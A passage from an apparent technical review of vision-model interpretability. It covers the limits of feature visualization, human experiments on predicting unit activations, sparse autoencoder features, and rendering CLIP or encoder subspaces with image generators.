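Even a search that always found the true maximum would leave a gap, because the highest point of a function reveals little about its other values. Imagine a unit whose activation depends on a single number x. Ordinary photographs have values from 0 to 6, and higher values belong to patterns that never occur in photographs. The activation is

a(x) = 2 max(0, 1 − |x − 3|) + 10 max(0, 1 − |x − 9|)

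which gives, for example:

| Input | x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | 2.5 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 2 |
| Zebra | 5 | 0 |
| Artificial stripes | 9 | 10 |

This unit detects dogs in photographs. Its visualization correctly shows stripes, because no other input activates it more. But someone who labels it "stripes" will wrongly expect it to respond to zebras and ignore dogs.

A regularizer of the right strength can fix this. If R is the distance by which x exceeds 6, the stripes incur a penalty of 3λ and the dog incurs none. The stripes still score higher at λ = 2, by 4 to 2, but the dog scores higher at λ = 3, by 2 to 1. The researcher can't tell which setting gives the more useful picture without already knowing how the unit behaves on photographs.

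Another unit might have only the second term, 10 max(0, 1 − |x − 9|). It never responds to any photograph, but it has the same maximum at the same place, so the two visualizations are identical without a regularizer. The picture alone therefore doesn't show whether a unit responds to photographs.

Cammarata and colleagues, who rely on the method, ask whether the stimuli that most excite a neuron are representative of it, and note that it might behave quite differently at lower activations.

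### Following synthetic images through the network

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gap matters in an unaltered network. If a synthetic cat picture shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs across the layers.

They used the output units of InceptionV1, because each of these stands for a known class. From the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which the network was trained, they drew 10 at random and made 10 visualizations for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

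- s_same: two photographs of the same class
- s_diff: photographs of different classes
- s_vis: a photograph and a visualization of the same class

They then put the result on a scale where 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

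The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

The low values in the earliest layers are a minor concern. These layers respond to edges and colours, which a good visualization could get wrong without misleading anyone, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument depends on the later layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to object parts and complex concepts, where paws and whiskers should have made a difference.

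They also tested whether the visualizations differed just because they were unlike the training data, using photographs from two other collections, one containing only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs showing the same kind of object were still much more similar than the visualizations were to photographs. An ordinary shift to unfamiliar images therefore doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations may be much further from the training data than either collection.

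Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes the two kinds of images along different paths, so the visualizations don't explain how it processes photographs. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what they measured. The correlation compares activations position by position, so an image with the right parts in unusual places would also score low. Visualizations often repeat the same part all over the image, while a photograph typically shows one animal. The experiment also tested only the output units of one network, using one visualization method, so the result may not hold for neurons in the early layers.

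Passing the test would not establish much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow is on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores the cow. A method such as VITAL, which makes the activations in some layers resemble those for photographs, could also do well partly because it optimizes for something close to what the test measures.

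### What one can predict from a maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization is guaranteed to let somebody predict how a unit behaves. In their theorem, the unit is a function f that takes an image with d values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which provides the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to predict the unit's activation on every possible image. Its error is the largest difference between the predicted and actual activation on any image.

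One simple decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Its error is never more than half the range:

error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee anything better, even if its user knows that f is a neural network. For every decoder and every network f, there is a network f′ with exactly the same visualization for which

error ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

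The proof needs only two functions of one variable. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1:

| | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f_1 | stays at 0 | rises to 1 |
| f_2 | rises to 1 | stays at 1 |

At x = 0.5, f_1 is 0 and f_2 is 1. Both functions have the same visualization, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both, and that prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A sufficiently large neural network can represent either function exactly. The same example shows that the visualization can't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the activation for a given image is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

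Knowing more about the function helps little. Both functions in the proof never decrease and are piecewise linear, so knowing that f has these properties doesn't improve the guarantee. For convex functions, the error can still be a quarter of the range. A known limit on how fast the activation can change helps with the easier question if the limit is low enough. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for constants and for straight lines in one variable, where two points determine the line.

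These worst-case results imply that a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether it is misleading, but not that most visualizations are. The error covers every possible image, including static that no user would encounter, and the decoder is given no information about the training data. A person who knows that the network was trained on photographs of animals and household objects may guess well, and in experiments viewers predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often misleading units arise in ordinary training.

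The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and results from 84 units of InceptionV1 weakly support this. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search tended to be the ones people had understood better (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, taken over the whole search, barely correlated with people's understanding.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise against relying on the method to audit a model that someone else has trained. They recommend that researchers studying their own networks use it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods such as real examples.

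### The case for visualization

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the strongest claim for the method in *Zoom In*, an essay about reverse-engineering InceptionV1. They argue that a visualization establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. A photograph doesn't establish this link because it may include things that don't affect the neuron, such as the clock around a curve.

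This is a real advantage, but it only shows that the picture makes the neuron fire. The artificial stripes in the toy example also make their unit fire, but that doesn't make the unit a stripe detector on photographs. The argument also applies more directly to the plain search than to the pictures people actually look at, because regularizers and the diversity reward add or remove visual details for reasons other than how strongly they excite the neuron.

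Olah and colleagues support their claim about the curve detectors with seven arguments, only one of which uses visualization. The other six use photographs, artificial curves, rotated images, the weights that lead into the neurons, the later neurons that use them, and a version of the detector whose weights the researchers set by hand.

Cammarata and colleagues ran several of these tests on the neuron whose strongest photographs included clocks. It fired in only 11 percent of cases, and mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted by hand more than 800 images from across the neuron's activation range, without seeing their activations. Images with clear curves were most common at high activations, and images with imperfect curves were most common at moderate ones. Together they accounted for about 55 percent of the neuron's average output, and some of the rest came from images with curves too subtle for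 him to notice. Artificial curves with the same orientation and curvature as the visualization raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average.

The other tests showed that the picture was a good guide to this neuron's ordinary behaviour, but they are practical mainly for simple shapes that a program can draw. For more complex neurons, such as one that seems to detect dogs' heads, Olah and colleagues consider a visualization combined with photographs a strong argument even without those tests. Their practice is close to what Geirhos and colleagues recommend. The two groups disagree mainly over whether the visualization is itself evidence or only suggests what to test.

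### Visualizing sparse autoencoder features

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars has no single correct picture. One way to avoid this problem is to maximize a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of a neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at most orientations, but not all. Gorton found features that detect curves at several of the missing orientations, and confirmed them with artificial curves.

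One neuron had seemed to detect curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders that favoured sparser descriptions, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. Gorton shows each visualization next to photographs sampled from ten levels of activation, so readers can see whether the weaker responses match it too. The results are selected examples, and Gorton doesn't claim to show how common they are.

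In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used visualization as a first step towards editing a small image classifier. For one autoencoder feature, the synthesized image changed from noise to circles to the dimpled texture of a golf ball. To test whether this feature controls the output, Flovik then strengthened the weights through which it acts. Before the edit, the classifier labelled a picture of a church and a golf ball as a church. Afterwards, it labelled the same picture as a golf ball.

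In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise from a compressed image in many steps. They had to change the search in several ways:

- A feature can be active at some steps and not at others, so they visualize it separately at up to three steps where it is most often among the strongest.
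- The search adjusts the compressed image, and the model's decoder turns the result into a picture at the end.
- Before each round, they can add as much noise as the model expects at that step. This helped for some features and harmed others.
- The search starts from an image that the model generated while they steered it with the feature. Without this starting image, every feature they tested ended in noise.

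Images synthesized for features of a sparse autoencoder were easier to recognize than those for raw channels of the same layer. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and another gave butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the others. One autoencoder feature gave a human figure at two of its three steps, and others gave roses, cables and waterfall foam.

The most interesting feature produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training images that activated it shared no object or texture, and matched the strokes only in their diagonal composition. Someone looking only at those images would probably have missed the pattern. The diagonal is unlikely to have come from the starting image, since images generated by steering with this feature showed no consistent diagonal.

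The comparison still has a weakness in the activations that the search reached:

| Component | Normal peak range | Visualization |
|---|---|---|
| Raw channel with animal parts | 3–5 | 14.3 |
| Raw channel with butterflies | 2.5–3.5 | 11.7 |
| Autoencoder feature with diagonal strokes | 3–4 | 10.6 |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski take the high values for the raw channels as a sign that the search found artificial patterns instead of what the channels normally respond to. But the diagonal strokes also push the feature to about three times its normal range, so a recognizable picture may be just as far from ordinary inputs as an unrecognizable one.

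They also tuned the settings by eye, separately for raw channels and autoencoder features. One feature's image was a muddy texture until they strengthened the regularization, after which it showed cables like those in the feature's training images. The regularization may have helped the search find what the feature responds to, as they suggest, but choosing settings by how the pictures look makes recognizable results more likely. For the diagonal feature, a more direct test would be to draw diagonals at many angles and measure the response, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves.

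## Whether viewers can predict a unit's behaviour from a synthetic image

The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues covers the worst case, so it does not show how well people can predict the behaviour of ordinary units. Researchers have tested this directly. If a picture conveys what a unit detects, someone who has studied it should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. If the picture only seems informative, that person should do no better than chance.

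Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiments on units inside a network. They tested channels of InceptionV1 and made the synthetic images with the method of *Feature Visualization*. In the standard version, a participant goes through a trial as follows:

1. One side of the screen shows nine images that excite the channel strongly, and the other side shows nine that excite it least. In some blocks of trials these reference images are synthetic, in others they are photographs.
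2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One is among those that excite the channel most in a collection of 50,000, the other among those that excite it least.
3. The participant picks the photograph that seems to belong with the strong images, and clicks a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they are.
4. The screen shows which photograph was right.

Participants don't need to know what a channel is. The experimenters told non-experts that a computer program had favourite images and asked them which of the two photographs would be another favourite.

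Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent, which makes the scores look better than they are. If a viewer knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this simple model, somebody with an accuracy of 80 percent knows the answer in 60 percent of the trials.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82 percent of trials with synthetic references and in 92 percent with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were more confident with photographs and 3.7 seconds faster on average.

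The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and 80 channels. It also varied how many references people saw:

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% |

Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels the experimenters had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This counts against the suspicion that published pictures come from unusually readable units, although a comparison with nine hand-picked channels and ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and don't know how the participants did it.

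### Why photographs are hard to beat

Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a baseline. The photographs worked well partly because the test images were also photographs, and the correct one came from the same small group of strongly activating photographs as the references. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly will probably show birds, and so will the correct test photograph. A viewer can choose correctly by matching the birds, without noticing that the unit responds to feathers.

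Borowski and colleagues defend the design by arguing that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't measure the advantage that synthetic images were supposed to have. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation, so the image for a unit that detects feathers should show feathers without beaks, claws or sky. Suppose one viewer concludes that this unit detects birds and another that it detects feathers. Both would choose a sparrow over a lorry, but if they saw two copies of the sparrow, one with its wing covered and one with its beak covered, only the second viewer would know which copy activates the unit more.

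### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues built an experiment on this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and slid a plain 90-by-90-pixel square across it. They kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought excited the channel more. Chance accuracy was again 50 percent.

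The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, and 50 in each condition passed the attention checks. Two of the researchers also completed every condition to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| References | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
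| None | 60% | 62% |

People did better than chance without references because some squares obviously hide more than others. Always choosing the copy with the more visible main object would have been correct in 63 percent of trials, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Synthetic images raised people's accuracy a little, but no more than photographs did. Under the guessing model, viewers knew the answer in 20 percent of trials without references and 34 percent with synthetic images.

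Viewers of synthetic images also agreed with one another less than any other group did, apparently because they interpreted the images differently. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.14 among viewers of synthetic images, 0.33 among viewers of photographs and 0.28 among people who had seen no references.

This result is weaker evidence against synthetic images than the earlier one. The statistical uncertainty allows for an advantage of about five percentage points in either direction. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so some trials may have been hard because the activations were close. Zimmermann and colleagues had hoped that a synthetic image would reveal whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face, but the square is large enough that it will often cover both.

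### Larger models and less extreme photographs

All these results come from one network, InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reused the first task to compare nine vision models. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and about 30 judged each of 767 units.

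With photographs as references, viewers were correct about 80 percent of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models weren't significant. Viewers did somewhat worse on two newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to interpret, and may have been harder to interpret with synthetic references.

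Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them (they did not try them on the transformers). They were more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still much more helpful. This improvement would be expected if that training removes some of the noise that the search exploits. The researchers made sure that each unit's synthetic images excited it at least as much as any photograph did, so weak activation does not explain why the synthetic images were less helpful.

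In both this experiment and the first one, viewers only had to tell the photographs that activated a unit most from those that activated it least. Borowski and colleagues had chosen these extremes to measure the best possible performance. To test a harder case, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for two models with test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images. It also dropped sharply with reference photographs, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

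The objection therefore weakens the case for synthetic images. The 82 percent score with these images in the first experiment shows that people can use them to recognize the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, but not that people can predict the unit's ordinary behaviour. With strongly activating photographs as references, people can predict that behaviour only to a limited extent.

### Right answers by elimination

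Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that even the easy task overstates what viewers understand. They replaced the nine strong photographs with nine from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Viewers should have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on a vision transformer.

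The weak references explain this. If several of them show corn, the unit evidently doesn't detect corn, and a viewer can rule out the test photograph that contains it. Elimination helps more with some models than with others, so it also distorts comparisons between them. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80, but the transformer's score is 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's is 23 points above its own.

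The finding is less of a problem for the comparison between synthetic images and photographs. In one condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw a single strong image and no weak ones, so they couldn't eliminate anything in this way. They still answered correctly more often with photographs (73 percent) than with synthetic images (64 percent).

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers. Clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the models, compared with about 50 for random clicking. Viewers' confidence is evidently a poor sign of their understanding, since participants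 were most confident when they described features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions.

### Units that respond to several things

Perhaps viewers do badly because many units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes features correspond to single units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) showed that testing neurons can hide differences between models, because some models mix unrelated patterns in one neuron more than others do.

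Sparse autoencoder features should be much easier to predict if this were the main problem. Testing enough of them with people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the viewer with a program. For each test photograph q, it computes

d(q) = average similarity of q to the strong references − average similarity of q to the weak references

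The similarity comes from a network trained to match people's judgments of how alike two images look. The estimated probability of a right answer is σ(α(d(q⁺) − d(q⁻))), where d is based on this similarity, q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit, q⁻ is the other photograph, α is a constant fitted to human answers, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

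The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on the same units; noise in the human data limits any method to about 0.82. They also correctly predicted which untested units a new group of 236 people would find easy or hard. Across 835 models, those that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54).

In one layer of InceptionV1, the original units already scored 0.91, and sparse autoencoder features scored about the same. In a layer of ResNet-50 where the original units scored 0.85, the features scored up to 0.92. Autoencoders may thus help where the original units are hard to read, but these scores use photographs as references, so they don't show whether synthetic images of the features would be more useful than synthetic images of the original units.

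The program compares how images look without identifying what a unit detects, and it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. People in the experiments may therefore be doing much the same thing, rather than working out what the unit detects. That would help explain why photographs work so well as references for other photographs.

### Predicting activations from a written explanation

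If a test requires a program to put its interpretation into words, the program can't rely on visual matching alone. Bills and colleagues introduced such a test in 2023 for neurons in language models. One model reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. A second model uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

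*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to sparse autoencoder features in vision models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model infers a concept from the captions and activations of five images that strongly excite the feature. The same language model, or another one, then predicts the activation of every patch in five more such images and five random ones. The random images test whether the concept also fits cases where the feature is inactive. The captions limit the test, because the concept can't include a texture that they omit.

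Chiaburu and colleagues compared the prediction scores with common substitutes, such as feature sparsity and how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations. The substitutes did not correlate with the prediction scores or with one another, so they can't replace a test of prediction.

### Whether newer synthetic images do better

The unfavourable comparisons all used the 2017 method or a close variant. MACO, which gives every picture the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs, might do better. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 participants did the occlusion task with MACO images, and the visualization condition significantly affected their odds of choosing correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a known class, so a viewer who recognizes a golf ball in the picture already knows what to look for. This is rarely true for a unit in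 the middle of a network.

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues also used MACO, but participants saw the MACO image together with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature responded, so the scores don't show what the synthetic image contributed. *Feature Visualization* recommended combining synthetic images with photographs. The closest test of that advice was the 2021 condition in which four synthetic images replaced four photographs, and accuracy didn't change. On present evidence, anyone who wants to know how a unit responds to photographs should look at photographs first, and these experiments have not shown that adding a synthetic image helps.

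### Predicting a unit without predicting the model

Even correct predictions of every activation would show only what the unit responds to. The occlusion task intervenes on the photograph, not on the unit. If later layers do not use the feather unit's output, people can predict its activations perfectly and still learn nothing about how the model classifies birds. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires explanations to allow precise interventions on the model's behaviour, as well as to be readable and testable.

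The units that people predict best may not be the important ones. Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that units with easily understood features matter less to a network than other units.

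## Generating images from a subspace or a single feature

Feature visualization synthesizes an input from scratch. With an image generator, researchers can instead take an actual input and show the part of its activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

1. Encode an image or a text as a vector x.
2. Describe the subspace by k unit vectors at right angles to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix W.
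3. Project x onto the subspace by multiplying it by P = WWᵀ.
4. Give Px to a generator that turns such vectors into images.

Using (I − P)x in the last step shows what remains after removing the subspace.

Much of this work uses CLIP, a pair of networks that encode images and texts as vectors in a shared space. Training makes the vectors for a photograph and its caption point in similar directions. Some image generators take CLIP vectors as input, so a researcher can alter the vector for a text and generate an image from the result.

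*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes an early example. The researchers rebuilt CLIP's image vectors from between 20 and 320 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and generated an image from each version using the same random seed. They also tried images that fool CLIP, such as an apple with a text label that makes CLIP classify it as an iPod. Their generator never drew an iPod from these vectors, although CLIP gave that caption a very high probability. The classification and the picture came from the same vector, so a picture can omit information that determines the model's answer.

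### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

Oldfield and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether CLIP's space has separate subspaces for what a picture shows and how it looks. Nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance, so they looked for a subspace for each part of speech. They encoded about 112,000 nouns, 18,000 adjectives, 7,300 verbs and 3,900 adverbs from the dictionary database WordNet, leaving out words that belong to more than one class. For the noun subspace, they chose the W that maximizes

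(1 − λ)‖WᵀX_noun‖² − λ(‖WᵀX_adj‖² + ‖WᵀX_verb‖² + ‖WᵀX_adv‖²)

Each matrix X holds the vectors of one word class, and λ is 1/2. The best W consists of the k leading eigenvectors of

C = (1 − λ)X_noun X_nounᵀ − λ(X_adj X_adjᵀ + X_verb X_verbᵀ + X_adv X_advᵀ)

which a computer finds in about a second.

The subtraction matters because nouns may vary most along directions in which all words vary. Suppose there are only nouns and adjectives, and their average squared values along two axes are 4 and 3 for nouns, and 3.9 and 0.5 for adjectives. A principal component analysis of the nouns would choose the first axis. The formula scores the first axis 0.05 and the second 1.25, and therefore chooses the second, along which adjectives hardly vary.

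CLIP vectors have length one and therefore lie on a sphere, but projecting them onto a subspace shortens them. Oldfield and colleagues solve this by mapping the vectors to a flat space that touches the sphere at their mean μ, projecting them there, and mapping the result back to the sphere. If a text's mapped vector has no component in the subspace, the result is μ, and the generator still produces an image from it, just as the logit lens always produces tokens.

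They showed the results with Paella, a text-to-image generator that uses CLIP. Given only an artist's name, Paella produced a mixture of portraits of the artist and works in the artist's style. Removing the noun subspace left only the artworks, and removing the adjective subspace left only the person. They also fitted a subspace to 2,758 animal names. Projecting "a photo of a crane" onto it gave birds instead of machines, and removing it from "a photo of a bass" gave guitars.

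Most of the pictures show what remains after removing a subspace, so they are only indirect evidence of what the subspace contains. The noun and adjective subspaces usually had 768 of 1,024 dimensions. Two subspaces of that size must share at least 512 dimensions, so they can't be non-overlapping subspaces for objects and appearance. For the artists' names, removing 32 noun dimensions was enough to eliminate the portraits.

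Oldfield and colleagues also ran two numerical checks that need no generator. When they projected word vectors onto the subspace for one word class, vectors of that class stayed long and the others became much shorter. The subspaces separated the classes better than subspaces that only maximized the variation of one class or only minimized that of the others. The test words came from the same database as the words used for fitting, so the result mainly shows that the fitting worked.

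The other check was image classification. CLIP normally assigns an image the label whose vector is closest in direction to the image's own. Projecting the image vectors onto the noun subspace beforehand raised one CLIP model's accuracy on 14 of 15 collections, for example from 56.5 to 57.8 percent on ImageNet. For the largest model tested, accuracy rose on 11. The first model's noun subspace had 500 of 512 dimensions, so the projection removed only 12. Ordinary principal component analysis with 500 dimensions barely changed accuracy, but this is a weak comparison because it discards the 12 dimensions along which the nouns vary least. Removing 12 random dimensions would have been a better comparison. The largest gain, from 37.8 to 44.7 percent, was on facial expressions, which aren't objects, so the projection may help for a reason other than isolating objects.

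Oldfield and colleagues state that the researcher has to choose k for each task and that the separation fails for some prompts. These limits affect the images as well as the subspaces. Parts of speech can't separate two meanings of the same noun, so "crane" needed its own subspace. Small changes to a generator's input can also produce a very different image, so a changed layout doesn't show that the subspace contained the layout.

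### Why the generator fills in what the projection removed

If a vector u is at right angles to the subspace, then Pu = 0 and

P(x + u) = Px

The generator receives the same input for x and x + u, regardless of what u represents. Any detail that depends on u must therefore come from the generator.

Suppose CLIP vectors had only two coordinates, one for how clearly a picture shows a dog and one for the dog's coat, with 1 for brown and −1 for black. A brown dog gives x = (3, 1), and projecting onto the dog axis gives Px = (3, 0). A black dog, with x = (3, −1), gives the same Px. The generator still has to give the coat some colour, and it will probably choose brown if most dogs in its training images were brown.

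The zero stands for a coat halfway between brown and black, not for an unknown colour. If the training images contained no such dogs, the generator was never trained on a vector like Px, and its output could be anything from an ordinary brown dog to a shapeless blur.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to methods that sharpen low-resolution images. In one example, the condition of some buildings barely affected the low-resolution version, so no decoder could determine it. In another, removing a group of houses did change the low-resolution version. Any decoder consistent with its input would draw something similar there, so a viewer can trust that part of the picture. Px likewise determines only some parts of an image rendered from a subspace, but all the parts look equally sharp.

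Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have found that generators fill in typical details. Their methods translate brain activity into vectors such as CLIP's and pass these to a generator. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) gave the generators the true vectors of the target images instead of vectors predicted from brain activity. The generators still didn't recover the images, but produced others with a similar meaning. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, warns that a strong generator can make a photorealistic picture of the right category from very little information. As the information decreases, the output approaches a typical example of the category.

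A good picture doesn't show that much information survived the projection, because a generator trained to make good images might produce one even if the projection had removed a great deal. *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) projected CLIP text vectors onto subspaces for particular concepts and got images about as good and varied as those from the original vectors.

Vectors unlike any in the training data can also produce odd pictures. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) averaged the CLIP vectors of a mountain and a beach and got a picture that sensibly combined the two. Subtracting one image's vector from another's should have left a palm tree but gave an odd picture, perhaps because the difference lay in a region that no image occupies.

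### How different decoders make an image

In pixel optimization, a program adjusts an image until the encoder maps it close to the target vector. *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a blog post, does this for a small version of DINOv3, an image network trained without text. This version summarizes each image in 384 numbers. To reduce noise, the post uses techniques familiar from feature visualization, including random crops and a total variation penalty. The image generated from the vector of an alpine photograph showed mountains, snow and a lake, but its colours were stronger than the original's and some objects were misplaced or duplicated. The post attributes much of this distortion to the method.

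The post also includes renderings of two sparse autoencoder features, both of which show strawberries. The pictures suggested that one feature stood for a single strawberry and the other for many. They couldn't show whether size, number or wholeness mattered, so the features were tested on real images. The first feature responded more to large strawberries and less when there were several. Its activation was 0.51 for a large whole strawberry and 0.07 for a large sliced one.

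A guided diffusion model adds knowledge of what photographs look like. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, used Stable Diffusion without further training. At each denoising step, their program estimates the final image x̂, passes it through the encoder f, and changes the predicted noise ε to

ε + w∇‖f(x̂) − f_target‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to the partly denoised image and w sets the strength of the guidance. This pushes the image towards the target vector f_target. One image takes about two and a half hours.

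For vectors from CLIP's image encoder, every generated image came closer to the target than any other photograph in a large collection. Yet three students gave the images an average of about 2.5 out of 4 for resemblance and realism. They recognized the main objects in about 90 percent of cases, but couldn't make out the grey fox in one image that matched its target very closely. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may not represent grey foxes well. Alternatively, the search may have exploited patterns that affect the encoder but mean little to people, as plain feature visualization does.

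Other decoders learn to invert a particular encoder. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, trained an addition to a diffusion model that takes the last feature map of an image classifier, a grid of activations for different places in the image. A trained decoder is much faster to run, but nothing in the generation process checks whether the result matches the target. Shirahama and colleagues measured how much difference this can make by comparing their method with an older trained decoder on ResNet-50. The average squared distances from the target vector were:

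| Image | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | 8.6 |
| Nearest other photograph in the collection | 70.7 |
| Trained decoder | 277.2 |

The trained decoder's images looked plausible but were much further from the target than an existing photograph.

A representation autoencoder also uses a trained decoder, but gives it far more information. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept an image encoder fixed and trained a decoder to rebuild images from the encoder's activations for every patch. For a 256-by-256-pixel image, a version of DINOv2 gives 256 activations of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total. The image has the same number of colour values, so the decoder has to fill in much less than one that works from 384 numbers. But part of its training rewards images that a second network can't distinguish from real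 ones, which encourages it to add realistic detail that the activations don't determine.

The decoder also learns from activations of real images, and edited or projected activations may differ from these. Zheng and colleagues found that adding noise to the activations during training improved images made from artificial activations but removed some fine detail. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) improved the reconstructions by summing the activations of several layers.

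The decoder affects what a viewer notices. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, a small change δ in the activation changes the image by about Jδ. A direction to which the decoder is very sensitive will therefore produce a striking change, whether or not that direction matters to the encoder or any later layer. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) passed the same 50,000 artificial activations through two decoders. The second, trained to be less sensitive to disagreements between layers, reduced the statistical distance between the generated images and real ones from 3.01 to 2.21, so the activations contained sharper structure than the first decoder showed.

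### Checking what the generator added

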